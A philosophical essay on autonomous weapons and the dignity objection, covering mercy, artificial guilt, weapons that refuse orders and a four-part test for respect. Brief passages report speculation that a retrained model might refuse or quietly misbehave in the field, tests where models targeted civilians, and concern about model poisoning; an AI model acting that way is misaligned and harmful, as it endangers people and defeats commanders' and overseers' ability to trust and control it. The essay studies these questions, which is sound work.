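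Schwarz and Renic respond that soldiers firing into the wood still understand what a human target is and what it means to kill one. But this requires only that someone who understands killing be in control, which is weaker than most critics' original demand that someone consider the individual. The officer who launched the aircraft also understood killing, so Schwarz and Renic have to show that he was not in control. That depends on whether the machine or its commander does the killing. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can use autonomous systems to extend their will instead of replacing it, and so keep control and responsibility.

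The appeal to human choice thus distinguishes the artillery officer from someone who releases a weapon over a whole region for a month, but it does not distinguish autonomous weapons as a class from other weapons. Heyns could accept this, as his example of the commander in the building shows.

### Handing over the choice is new

Schwarz and Renic mainly answer that earlier weapons never took over the human role in deciding whom to kill. CAPTOR, for example, detected submarines, whereas the weapons that worry critics would identify targets by much broader criteria and act with far more autonomy. Heller had accused critics of imagining that a machine decides as a person does. Schwarz and Renic reply that their objection does not depend on this assumption, because they object to the removal of human judgement.

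This deals with the accusation and gives critics the difference between a shell and an autonomous weapon that they need to answer the comparison argument. The difference is somewhat blurred, because a mine already "selects" whoever steps on it. But a pressure switch is very different from software that sorts people into combatants and civilians, a judgement that armies used to leave to soldiers.

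Critics must still explain why handing this judgement to a machine wrongs the target. Armies have adopted many new methods that wronged nobody merely by being new. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, warns that merely asserting a threat to dignity would beg the question. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), the philosopher Leonard Kahn complains that opponents have not agreed on any property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. Selection of the target by a machine could be such a property, but critics would still have to show that it is always inconsistent with dignity. Their argument for this rests on the premises that Sparrow, Asaro and Heyns share, and the newness of the machine's role will not persuade anyone who rejects those premises.

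Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, complains that Schwarz and Renic never explain why machines with no idea of the value of life would make war more violent. This partly misses their point, since a killing can wrong someone without adding to the violence. But he is right to ask what the human decision does for the person who dies. Schwarz and Renic describe officers who approve up to 80 computer-suggested targets an hour by repeatedly clicking "accept". They mean this as a warning about automation, but it also shows that a human decision to kill can involve little judgment.

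### The hateful soldier

Critics of the dignity objection also compare machines with the worst soldiers. Suppose a soldier who hates the enemy finds the sergeant wounded and unarmed. The sergeant begs for his life, and the soldier shoots him for pleasure. A human being looked at this particular man, heard his appeal and decided to kill him. Yet it would be absurd to call the sergeant's death more dignified than one from a lawful, painless strike by a machine. Zając adds that robots are incapable of rape, of most forms of torture and of deliberate humiliation.

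The critics can agree with all of this. They say a human decision is necessary for respect, not that it is enough, and a murderer violates dignity in a different and worse way. Schwarz and Renic know of no critic whose case depends on soldiers being good.

A lawful killing is a harder case for those who hold that respect must enter into the decision to kill. A sniper who despises the sergeant as vermin might shoot him while he is armed and at his post, in accordance with every rule. On their view, this sniper wrongs the sergeant too, even though the law permits the shot. Zając gives the example of a sniper who shoots a war criminal to stop him hurting a civilian, and observes that the outcome is the same whether the sniper acts from cruelty or mercy. He concludes that enemies have a right to be treated in a certain way but not to be thought of in a certain way.

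A critic of autonomous weapons might reply that the hateful sniper does wrong the sergeant, but that no law could regulate what snipers feel. Autonomous weapons are easier to regulate because everyone knows in advance that the machine has no respect for anyone. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that these weapons introduce a new kind of wrong, since human soldiers can also kill without respect. How much autonomous weapons would add to that wrong depends on whether human soldiers usually show the respect that machines lack.

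Kahn goes further and argues that dignity may sometimes require the use of autonomous weapons. In one of his cases, an officer in a just war must capture a position to prevent mass attacks on civilians. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians themselves, but the officer also has machines that reliably tell civilians from combatants. Even supposing that using the machines expresses contempt for the enemy soldiers, Kahn thinks the officer must use them, because failing to protect civilians violates a more basic kind of dignity than contempt does. He admits that he asserts this ranking rather dogmatically. Still, a critic who would send the soldiers has to justify to the civilians putting the enemy's dignity above theirs.

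### Mercy

Zając thinks one dignity argument survives: a machine cannot show mercy to a soldier whom it may lawfully kill. Human Rights Watch and Heyns emphasize this point, but Zając doubts that such mercy does good overall.

His example comes from the American Civil War. As Confederate troops fled across a bridge, the Union general Ulysses Grant declined to turn his artillery on them, partly because he "had not the heart" and partly because he expected to capture them soon. Over the following week, these troops fought his army in some of the most desperate combat of the war. Grant's mercy had put his own men at risk. Zając notes that Grant at least had the authority to take that risk and understood most of the situation, whereas a private who spares an enemy usually has neither that authority nor that understanding. Saxton similarly regards mercy as praiseworthy but not required, particularly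 when it endangers one's own side.

The argument works better for soldiers than for robots. If a robot spares someone who later destroys another robot, much less is lost than if he had killed a soldier. Zając acknowledges this for child soldiers, whom he considers wholly innocent. He would have commanders order robots to capture them or use non-lethal weapons. He does not want the robots to feel pity, because a suitable order would protect the children without it. He also expects armies to stop sending untrained conscripts and children into battle once autonomous weapons make them useless there. This seems optimistic about armies that already treat such people as expendable.

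### Violations that nobody can see

Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist in Australia, raises a practical problem in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Armed forces will probably prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous operation and remote control. When such a drone kills someone, outsiders cannot tell which mode it was in, so they would have to say that the attack may or may not have violated the victim's dignity, depending on the mode.

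Baker does not claim that this refutes the objection, since a peeping Tom violates his victim's privacy even if nobody ever catches him. But Baker thinks invisible violations are an odd basis for regulating war, where the rules mostly aim to reduce physical harm and suffering. He also argues that dignity, in the sense of a worth all human beings share, is a recent idea that was uncommon in English before the twentieth century. He notes that China's submissions to the United Nations talks raised nearly every standard objection to these weapons except the dignity objection.

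An idea's age is not evidence against it. The switch is a serious problem for enforcing a ban, but it would be just as serious if the ban were based on accountability or protecting civilians. Baker's point about harm is stronger, though the law also protects the dead, who cannot suffer.

### Whether campaigners should rely on dignity

Because autonomous weapons are not alone in offending against dignity, Sharkey advises campaigners to use the argument only alongside others. She grants that it makes a good rallying cry but finds it vague. As an example, she cites the president of KAIST, a South Korean university, who promised after researchers called for a boycott that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. It was unclear from this promise whether he had also ruled out other military research, or other software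 that replaces human decisions. Sharkey is more convinced by the argument that machines cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants and show no sign of acquiring the necessary understanding.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer give campaigners the opposite advice, which is to put dignity first. They warn that an argument about whether machines can distinguish civilians from soldiers fails if the technology improves, and that it implies using these weapons on soldiers is acceptable. Their warning is sound, and Heller's position illustrates it. He would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do, and he would put the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines never reach that standard. Sharkey's argument could persuade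 him, but only while the machines perform badly.

The exchange has since turned to how much AI changes. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats AI as the latest step in a long effort, from artillery to strategic bombing and precision missiles, to put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. It argues that AI speeds up this trend without fundamentally altering its moral structure. Schwarz and Renic agree that the problem is not entirely new but think that autonomous weapons intensify it. The comparison with older weapons has made it very hard to maintain that killing a soldier violates his dignity whenever nobody has considered him individually. Critics can still claim that a person must choose whom to kill, since Heller and Zając have shown only that this claim needs a defence that does not simply appeal to dignity, not that it is false.

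## Whether weapons should have moral emotions even if they could

Suppose engineers went well beyond Arkin's guilt variable and built a weapon that sometimes held its fire out of something like pity. Some researchers who want machines to behave ethically think emotions would make the machines behave worse, and an army would have other objections.

### Whether emotions would spoil the machine's judgement

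The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson hold that an ethical robot should recognise people's feelings but have none itself. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, which they wrote with Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), they argue that people get carried away by their feelings and act badly, so it is better to follow an ethical principle. The robot still has to know when someone is afraid or in pain to treat them properly. The Andersons' main example is a robot that helps an old person live at home. They would sometimes keep a human in charge, for instance where people disagree about the ethics, as people do about killing by machine.

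Arkin argued for autonomous weapons partly because they would be free from fear and anger, and Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* adds freedom from hunger and fatigue. A weapon with emotions might lose part of this advantage.

Arkin would build in guilt and leave out rage, a choice armies don't have with recruits. This works for his ethical adaptor. A formula that switches off the bombs after an unexpected death is itself a principle, so it isn't subject to "the whims of emotion" that the Andersons contrast with principles.

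Choosing which emotions to include would be harder in a more complex machine. Matthias Scheutz, the roboticist who worked with Arkin on the robot for people with Parkinson's, thinks a machine with human-like ways of thinking could develop emotions that nobody designed. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Scheutz describes guilt and infatuation as states that keep interrupting other thoughts and pulling attention back to the past. He compares them to "thrashing", when a computer spends its time moving data in and out of memory instead of doing its work. Nobody programs a computer to thrash; it happens because of how the parts interact. If Scheutz is right, engineers who built a machine complex enough for real guilt might get anger as well, and the Andersons could not be sure of keeping emotions out of such a machine.

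Even compassion can lead to worse decisions, as Zając says Grant's pity for the fleeing Confederates did. But Scheutz thinks emotion might help. Working out all the consequences of an act takes too long in a fight, and he expects coded rules like those in Arkin's governor to miss situations their designers did not foresee. A quick sense that something is going badly might stop the machine in time. He adds that emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical decisions, and that researchers have no agreed way to compare emotional control with other kinds. A rule to hold fire in unfamiliar situations might work as well, so this argument for adding emotions is still weak.

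### Trusting the machine too much

People tend to treat machines that move by themselves as if they had minds. Scheutz found that they do this even with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and this tendency leads to the dilemma in his title. If a robot carer shows no emotion, a patient may conclude that it does not care about her. If it fakes emotion, she may grow attached to a robot that cannot return the attachment and could exploit it. If its emotions are real, it can suffer. Scheutz concludes that engineers should still build machines with real emotions, as the lesser evil.

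His worry about one-sided attachment goes back to an earlier paper, *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*. More recently, Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022) also warned of deception and of robots influencing people without their noticing, in *Examining attachment to robots*. They hoped to reduce these risks while keeping the benefits of attachment.

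All of this concerns companions and carers, and few people are likely to become attached to a weapon. The danger with weapons is that people will overestimate them. An officer who hears that a drone has guilt may suppose that it will hesitate when a decent soldier would, but Arkin's adaptor does nothing until after the first unexpected harm. A legislator may vote to buy a weapon described as having a conscience when she would have rejected the same weapon described as having an error counter. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher who also contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, warns that describing machines in words normally used for humans can give people the wrong expectations of them.

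Some evidence suggests that people readily hold robots accountable for what they do. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay by the philosopher Zac Cogley, describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Players had to find seven hidden items. The researchers made sure that everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted that each player had found only five. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the players held the robot accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable. The experimenters were in fact operating Robovie from another room. If people blame a weapon in the same way, they may pay less attention to the officer who launched it. The experiment doesn't show that people readily trust robots, though, since many players argued with Robovie.

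Arkin's 2007 survey, reported in Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, suggests that the public may be warier than this argument assumes. Averaged over six military roles, 85 per cent of respondents accepted the use of a human soldier and 51 per cent accepted an autonomous robot, even though the question specified that the robot would follow the same rules of engagement. For crowd control, 30 per cent accepted the robot. The respondents were volunteers. The question also didn't mention emotions, so a robot with a "conscience" might have done better.

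Arkin himself warned in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that artificial emotions are designed to encourage people to become attached to machines, and that this can do harm if left unchecked. He proposed building models of morality into the robot to deal with this. That might help with a companion robot, which could have a rule against exploiting a lonely owner. But with a weapon, people might trust the model of morality itself too much.

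An army could avoid most of the problem by calling the variable an error limit and explaining exactly what it does. The weapon would work just as well, but nobody could then cite its moral emotions to answer critics who say machines lack them.

### Who sets the conscience

Somebody has to set the weights and thresholds for a machine's guilt, decide how much, if at all, important missions reduce that guilt, and decide who may override it. The Dakota Digital Academy essay, which defends autonomous weapons, concedes that other armed forces could build a similar machine that fires in cases of doubt.

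The essay also addresses whose morality the machine should have. It supports moral variety among robots generally, so a care robot in Saudi Arabia might have different habits from one in Europe. For weapons, it relies on the existing wide agreement on the law of war, since Saudi Arabia and the United States have both ratified the main principles of the Geneva Conventions. This is a reasonable answer for a machine that only obeys the law. But a compassionate weapon would also need a setting for when to spare someone whom the law allows it to kill, and there is no such agreement on that.

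A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, shows how an army may react to a supplier's chosen values. Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept limits beyond those in the law. The dispute was about how the AI could be used, not about emotions. Fortune (2026) reported that the president ordered the government to stop using the company's AI and that the defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model". According to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, he complained that Claude had "a soul, a 'constitution'—not the US Constitution", referring to the principles Anthropic builds into it.

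Suppliers can also adjust a model's willingness to refuse. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, quotes Anthropic's legal complaint, which describes the model as "less prone to refuse" when the military uses it. If weapons had compassion, a company that voters cannot remove or a ministry trying to win a war might control how much they had.

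States also shape their soldiers' consciences, through training and propaganda. But parents and others form a recruit's conscience before he joins, and a commander cannot weaken every soldier's conscience overnight, whereas a single software update could do this to every weapon that runs the software.

### Enemies who exploit compassion

An enemy who learned which signs make a weapon hold its fire could fake them. Soldiers might lie down as if wounded, for example. People can fall for such tricks too, but they react differently and talk to one another, whereas a trick that works on one machine will probably work on every machine with the same software.

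Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Cogley suggests that the aircraft might do this because it knows that other enemy soldiers recently pretended to surrender and then attacked the troops who had stopped firing. A machine that learns from experience could learn to ignore white flags. Designers could forbid this with a fixed rule, but the rule would leave the machine open to the same trick again.

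The law of war already requires human soldiers to take that risk. They must spare people who surrender, even though an enemy may fake surrender, which is a crime. As with mercy, the risk is easier to accept when a robot takes it, unless the robot is protecting people.

How easily an enemy can exploit the machine also depends on how its designers build its conscience. The Dakota essay favours weapons that learn moral habits from examples, somewhat as children do. Arkin objects that nobody could reconstruct such a machine's reasons or reliably predict what it would do. The essay replies that people are also unpredictable and mostly justify their moral choices afterwards. Unpredictability would make the machine harder for an enemy to fool, but also harder for its own commander to trust. A machine that followed a short list of rules would be more predictable, but anyone who got a copy of the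 rules could look for gaps in them.

### Weapons that refuse orders

Soldiers already have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), the lawyers Grimal and Pollard ask whether future robots should do the same, and they propose "robot rules of engagement". The robot would keep checking the target and the expected civilian harm. It would also look for signs that the commander was acting out of revenge or self-preservation, and it would reject orders that resulted from human error, even lawful ones. A separate system would make each determination.

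Grimal and Pollard compare this to the anti-stall system in an aircraft, which lowers the nose when the pilot has raised it too far. They acknowledge that such systems can fail. A faulty one led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019. A robot that wrongly refused an order could likewise cause deaths, for instance if it had been ordered to protect troops under attack.

Their robot needs no emotions of its own. It recognises vengefulness in the commander without sharing it, much as the Andersons recommend. Arkin's governor can also block an unlawful attack without feeling guilt or pity, so the duty to disobey unlawful orders is not a reason to give weapons moral emotions.

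Grimal and Pollard expect each state to decide which orders its weapons should refuse and to program them accordingly. They say an American soldier may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful, while German practice also requires orders to be compatible with human dignity and useful for service. A German weapon might therefore refuse, on grounds of dignity, an order that an American one would carry out, even though neither would have feelings about it.

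Moral emotions matter when a weapon refuses a lawful order out of pity. Heyns would see this as the purpose of a conscience, and a conscience that never stopped a lawful attack would add nothing to the governor. But a commander has to know whether the attack will happen. The Republic quoted Michael as wanting a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle" of the Pentagon's work on autonomous weapons. He was talking about Anthropic, but a commander could say the same of a drone. Software might also refuse more suddenly than soldiers would, because a whole fleet could refuse at once.

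Whether such a refusal is a fault depends a good deal on the mission. If the aircraft over the ammunition depot had spared the sergeant, the army would have lost an opportunity but could have sent another aircraft in the morning. If a drone refuses to fire on men who are overrunning a friendly position, the people it was sent to protect may die. An army could allow for this by letting weapons refuse only when nobody depends on them for protection, or by having them ask a person to confirm the order. Confirmation would give the officer a second look at the target, but it needs time and a working radio link.

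Armies might also face refusals that nobody intended. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* speculates that a general-purpose model retrained to operate deadly weapons might go along with its training and then refuse, or quietly misbehave, in the field. A commander could not rely on such a weapon to obey, or know what it objected to.

### A weapon with interests of its own

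If a weapon really felt guilt or compassion, it could suffer, and its owners would have to justify sending it to war. Sparrow reached this conclusion in *Killer Robots* (2007) through an argument about punishment. He asks who could be responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, and one candidate is the weapon itself. He argues that people can hold a machine responsible only if they can punish it, and can punish it only if it can suffer.

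Sparrow argues that docking any wages a robot earned, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. Friction in its gears would not satisfy a grieving relative who asked whether it had suffered enough. If people later learned that another robot had dropped the bomb, they would also have to feel that they had seriously wronged the punished robot and owed it something.

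A machine that met these conditions would be a moral person. States wanted autonomous weapons partly to fight without risking their soldiers' lives. But if the weapons were moral persons, Sparrow writes, "Our machines would have become our soldiers", and destroying one would matter as much as killing a soldier. He believes no machine will ever meet the conditions, though he does not try to prove it.

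Cogley thinks that a robot could be responsible without being able to suffer. His "machine guilt" requires the robot to represent that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and then to change how it evaluates its options. Criticism from people would trigger this process without hurting the robot, since designers could leave out the sensors that cause pain in animals. However, Cogley admits that guilt is unpleasant in people and only supposes that engineers could build a version that is not. Leaving out pain sensors would not guarantee this, because guilt does not come from physical injury.

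Painless guilt might improve the robot's behaviour, which may be enough for someone who thinks punishment exists to correct offenders. It would not satisfy Sparrow's grieving relative, who wants the robot to suffer for what it did.

A robot that feels no pain might still have interests. Many philosophers hold that the capacity to suffer is enough to make a being matter morally, but some think that having goals of its own might be enough too. Cogley's robots act on something like beliefs, desires and values, so on the second view they might matter morally even though they feel no pain. Arkin's adaptor has neither feelings nor goals of its own, so nobody needs to worry about its welfare.

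Scheutz takes the possibility of suffering more seriously. He imagines replacing the neurons in a human brain one by one with artificial parts that do the same job, and sees no reason to rule out suffering in a machine just because it is not made of living tissue. He is still willing to create machines that can suffer, because he thinks they would prevent greater suffering among people who would otherwise form one-sided bonds with unfeeling robots. He compares this to having children, who will also suffer at times. The comparison fits weapons poorly, because they are built for battle and few parents have children for that purpose. LaGrandeur adds that extreme guilt can be self-destructive in people and wonders whether a machine that felt it might commit "suicide".

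Sending a weapon that can feel to war seems harder to justify than sending soldiers, who also feel a great deal. A volunteer has agreed to go, and a conscript may at least be defending his own country and family, but a weapon would have no life outside the war. Its makers could design it to be willing, but that would hardly count as consent, since they would have chosen its answer. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but cannot be held fully responsible for what they do. His point is about responsibility, but the comparison also applies to the weapon's own interests. People object to the use of child soldiers partly because of what war does to the children, and much the same objection might apply to using a machine that could suffer without understanding why it was fighting.

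Human Rights Watch objects that machines lack felt compassion, but a weapon that felt compassion would itself have a strong claim not to be sent to war. Arkin's design avoids this difficulty because the guilt in it is not felt.

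## Whether respect must be felt or only acted on

A guard can show recognition respect to a prisoner he despises. If respect is only a way of giving weight to someone's standing, a machine that feels nothing might also be capable of it, and the dignity objection would then apply only to badly designed weapons. Sparrow and others think a machine would also have to understand what it means to kill, because nobody can give a life its due weight without that understanding.

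### Respect as a way of weighing reasons

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a robot could act for moral reasons, and be responsible for what it did, without feeling anything. She imagines a team that is building a robot to be a moral agent and can give it any capacity except consciousness, by which she means felt experience, such as pain. She accepts that the robot would need access consciousness, meaning that its information must be available to its memory and reasoning.

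Acting for a reason takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and many of these have no feeling attached. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. In another of Semler's examples, a man is choosing between two paths home, and taking the shorter one would injure a bystander. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury against taking the shorter path, and be able to change his choice accordingly.

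The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of its reasons. Semler replies that people make many moral decisions without such a feeling, and sometimes have to decide against what they feel. If we learned that someone had made a long series of sensible moral decisions without her feelings playing any part, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to moral reasons.

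Respect doesn't seem to require feeling in every decision. A tired judge may feel nothing for the last defendant of the day and still respect him by giving his case full attention. But the judge has felt pity and remorse on other days, and those feelings may have taught him what a prison sentence means. His example therefore doesn't support Semler's bolder claim that something could be a moral agent without ever having felt anything.

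### Ethics as a realm of meanings

Sparrow argues that the most basic obstacle to building an ethical robot is that "ethics is a realm of meanings". To reason and behave ethically, people have to understand what their actions mean. He thinks anyone who expects a programmed machine to behave ethically without becoming a full moral agent must be assuming some form of behaviourism, the doctrine that having a mind is only a matter of behaving in certain ways.

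Suppose two sentries each let an enemy stretcher party pass. One follows a rule against firing at stretcher bearers, while the other sees men trying to save their friend. Both hold fire, but doing so means something different to each.

If the next party carries its wounded man on a door, the sentry with the rule may shoot. Someone who thinks respect needs no feeling can therefore say that understanding a situation is the ability to act correctly in cases that no rule covers. Semler adopts a similar account from the philosopher Alison Hills, in which people who understand why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar act. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

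This view also concerns what happens inside the machine, so it is not behaviourism. A program that looked up its response to every possible scene in an enormous table might behave exactly like the sentry who understands, but it would not be weighing the wounded man's life.

Sparrow's charge fits Arkin's work better. In a footnote, Arkin and colleagues deny that the robot "actually is experiencing any internal sense of guilt as a human might", so it would be unfair to accuse them of passing off a number as a feeling. But they also credit a law-abiding robot with compassion, which they have not modelled. The word can refer only to the robot's conduct, and this comes close to the behaviourism that Sparrow rejects.

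The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks that people need moral emotions to use the concept "morally wrong" correctly. He compares someone without them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can work out which things are red, but he thinks she cannot grasp how colours relate to moods, because that depends on how colours look. Semler replies that the woman still has the concept of red, and can learn that blue makes people feel calm. In the same way, a machine that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and that pain affects how people act. Semler thinks this is enough for the machine to know its obligations.

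Someone can know an obligation without caring about it. He might know that a human life has great value as he knows the height of a mountain. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life, though they admit that critics have struggled to explain why it matters much whether a machine or a human does the killing. If understanding a life's value means knowing what follows from it, Semler gives good reasons to doubt that this is impossible for machines. If it means caring, the critics have to show that a decision cannot respect a person unless the decision-maker cares about him.

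### The soldier who does not care

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) tried to show this with an argument about reasons. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains that they begin with the traditional rule that a state going to war must have a just cause and must fight for the sake of that cause. A government that repels an invasion only as a pretext for seizing oilfields breaks this rule. They extend the rule to everything soldiers do in battle, so that anyone who decides whether another person lives or dies must act for the right reasons. On a common account, acting for a reason requires something like a belief that the reason counts in favour of the act. They think machines have no such attitudes, so an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, however well it chooses its targets.

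They illustrate this with two soldiers in a just war of self-defence, both of whom obey the rules of distinction and proportionality. One is a racist who joined the army because most of the invaders belong to an ethnic group he longs to kill. All his shots are lawful, but he fires them out of hatred. The other is a sociopath, who perhaps joined because he loves following orders. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason not to do it. They argue that anyone troubled by sending the sociopath to war should be just as troubled by sending a machine.

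Purves, Jenkins and Strawser regard the lack of right reasons as a serious objection, but one that other considerations could outweigh, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, while an ordinary mine chooses nobody. They agree that the selective mine would still be better for civilians. It is hard to believe that a soldier killed by the selective mine would have a complaint that he would not have had against the ordinary one.

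The sociopath also differs from a machine in ways that may explain why he is troubling. In the example he keeps to the rules, but readers may still suspect that he would shoot prisoners if told to. And he lacks the concern that people expect from a human being but not from a machine. People may therefore be disturbed by his character rather than by anything he does to the enemy he shoots. Zając, who holds that enemies have a right to be treated in a certain way but no right to be thought of in a certain way, would presumably say that the sociopath does not wrong them.

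Purves, Jenkins and Strawser designed their argument to apply to weapons and not to other machines. Dombrovszki replies that it also applies to driverless cars. A car that cannot avoid a crash may have to steer towards one person or another, and like an autonomous weapon, it has no moral reasons for its choice. The comparison is imperfect because nobody builds a car to kill people. Nagel's principle concerns what people do to others intentionally, so someone who follows it could accept the car and still object to the weapon. But if the requirement for moral reasons covers every decision about life and death, as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser word it, then it applies to the car too.

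*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that sending an autonomous weapon is morally better than sending soldiers, unless the soldiers are ideal, because the weapon cannot act for the wrong reasons. Regular soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee that they will. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that hatred is worse than indifference. But the paper grants that the weapon does not act for the right reasons either, so it gives no ground for saying that the weapon respects anyone.

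Semler challenges the claim that machines cannot have the right reasons. She says a robot acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps him because of this. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had also argued that nobody can program moral judgement, because no set of rules captures it. Semler answers that this is a problem with how engineers program machines, and that a machine without consciousness does not have to follow a moral rulebook. Her answer is stronger now than it would have been in 2015, because language models learn from examples of human writing rather than from a list of moral rules. She does not claim that any existing machine acts for moral reasons.

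### A test in four parts

In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College argues that respect lies in the reasons for an act. An attacker doesn't have to communicate with his target, who may not even know he is there, but his reasons must take account of the respect he owes that person. Pfaff compares this with a trial, where a human judge can ask whether she would have done the same in the defendant's place and may find a reason for leniency that nobody had listed beforehand. He thinks machines may learn to recognise many relevant facts but will still consider only reasons to harm someone, not reasons to refrain.

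That is too strong as a claim about all machines, since the prohibitions in Arkin's ethical governor are reasons to refrain. But it is useful to ask which reasons a machine can take into account, and whether they have anything to do with the person in its sights. The arguments so far suggest that a weapon's decision respects its target only if the system meets four conditions:

1. It represents the target as a person.
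2. It lets that fact count in the decision.
3. It can hold its fire because of that fact, even when the law permits the attack.
4. It can answer for the decision.

To represent someone as a person, a weapon would have to connect the label "person" with what follows from it, for instance that the person can be afraid, may be about to surrender, and would lose something by dying, as would others. Attaching the label to a shape in an image is not enough. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who wrote part of the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, is convinced that an agent can behave ethically only if it can model itself and others and predict the consequences of its own actions and theirs.

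Engineers could test whether the system gives any weight to the fact that a target is a person. They could replace the sergeant at the ammunition depot with an uncrewed gun of equal military value. If the system reaches its decision in the same way, it gave no weight to the sergeant's being a person.

The system does not have to spare the sergeant. A sniper who thinks about what he is doing and then shoots may have given the sergeant's life its due weight. But the sergeant's life must be able to change the decision, perhaps when killing him would gain almost nothing. This is Semler's requirement that an agent would have acted differently if its reasons had been different.

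The need to answer for the decision comes from Nagel's idea that an attacker should be able to justify his act to the victim. Answering for the decision means giving an honest account of the reasons and taking responsibility for the act.

None of the conditions mentions feeling. Someone who believes respect must be felt can still accept the test, but has to explain which conditions a machine without feelings could never meet.

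| Condition | Ethical governor | Ethical adaptor | Weapon run by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the target as a person | Barely, through facts such as "wounded" | No | Perhaps |
| Lets that count | Only once he is out of the fight | No | Unknown without testing |
| Can hold fire because of it | Not if he is a lawful target | No, it holds fire because of earlier victims | Perhaps |
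| Can answer for the decision | No, it only reports which rule applied | No, people review its conduct | It can give reasons but probably cannot take responsibility |

### The governor and the adaptor

The governor checks, for example, whether the sergeant is inside the kill zone and whether a protected building is nearby. It would make the same checks for an uncrewed gun and reach the same result. It treats him differently only if he surrenders or is wounded, because a gun can't surrender or be wounded. This is a real but limited regard for persons, and it comes from the law.

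Until then, the calculation gives no weight to the sergeant's life. The governor never compares the military gain with the targeted man's death. When it blocks an attack, it reports which rule applied, but that report contains no justification that anyone could offer to a victim.

Enemy soldiers do not count toward the adaptor's guilt variable. Once that variable reaches its maximum, the robot will spare the next soldier it meets because of the bystanders it killed earlier, just as it would spare an empty tank.

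Giving the adaptor real feelings would not make it respect enemy soldiers. If the helicopter in Arkin's simulation truly suffered over the two civilians its bomb had killed, it would still give no weight to the lives of the soldiers it attacked next. The adaptor lacks respect for those soldiers because its decisions don't take their lives into account, and an engineer could change that without making the helicopter feel anything.

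### A weapon run by a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Many can also describe pictures, follow written instructions and explain their answers. An army could build a weapon that sends its camera images and orders to a language model, which would write out its reasoning and then choose "attack" or "hold".

Such a model might infer from a picture of men around a grave that they are mourning, without a rule about funerals. It is much closer to Pfaff's judge than the governor is, because it can bring in facts that its designers did not list. It may also represent the men as persons. Semler grants that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately, but does not claim that they possess them. She suggests that a system with moral concepts should be able to combine them freely in new thoughts and to tell moral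 rules from conventions.

It is harder to know whether the men's standing affects the decision. The model might write that every human life matters and then choose "attack". That sentence may have contributed to the choice, or the model may have written it only because people often write such things in similar texts. To find out, engineers would have to run the same scene many times with small changes, such as swapping the sergeant for the uncrewed gun or making the depot less important. If the model approved killing the sergeant for a trivial gain as readily as it approved destroying the gun, its remark about human life would have made no difference.

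In the Vals AI tests, general-purpose models often targeted civilians, which is discouraging. A system that does this is clearly not giving civilians' standing its due weight. However, the tests measured what the models did and not why, so they do not rule out that a better model could give weight to a person's standing.

A language model could refuse a lawful attack by choosing "hold", but it would pass the test only if it did so because of the person. It might instead hold its fire because of an odd phrase in its orders, and the two refusals could look the same to an observer.

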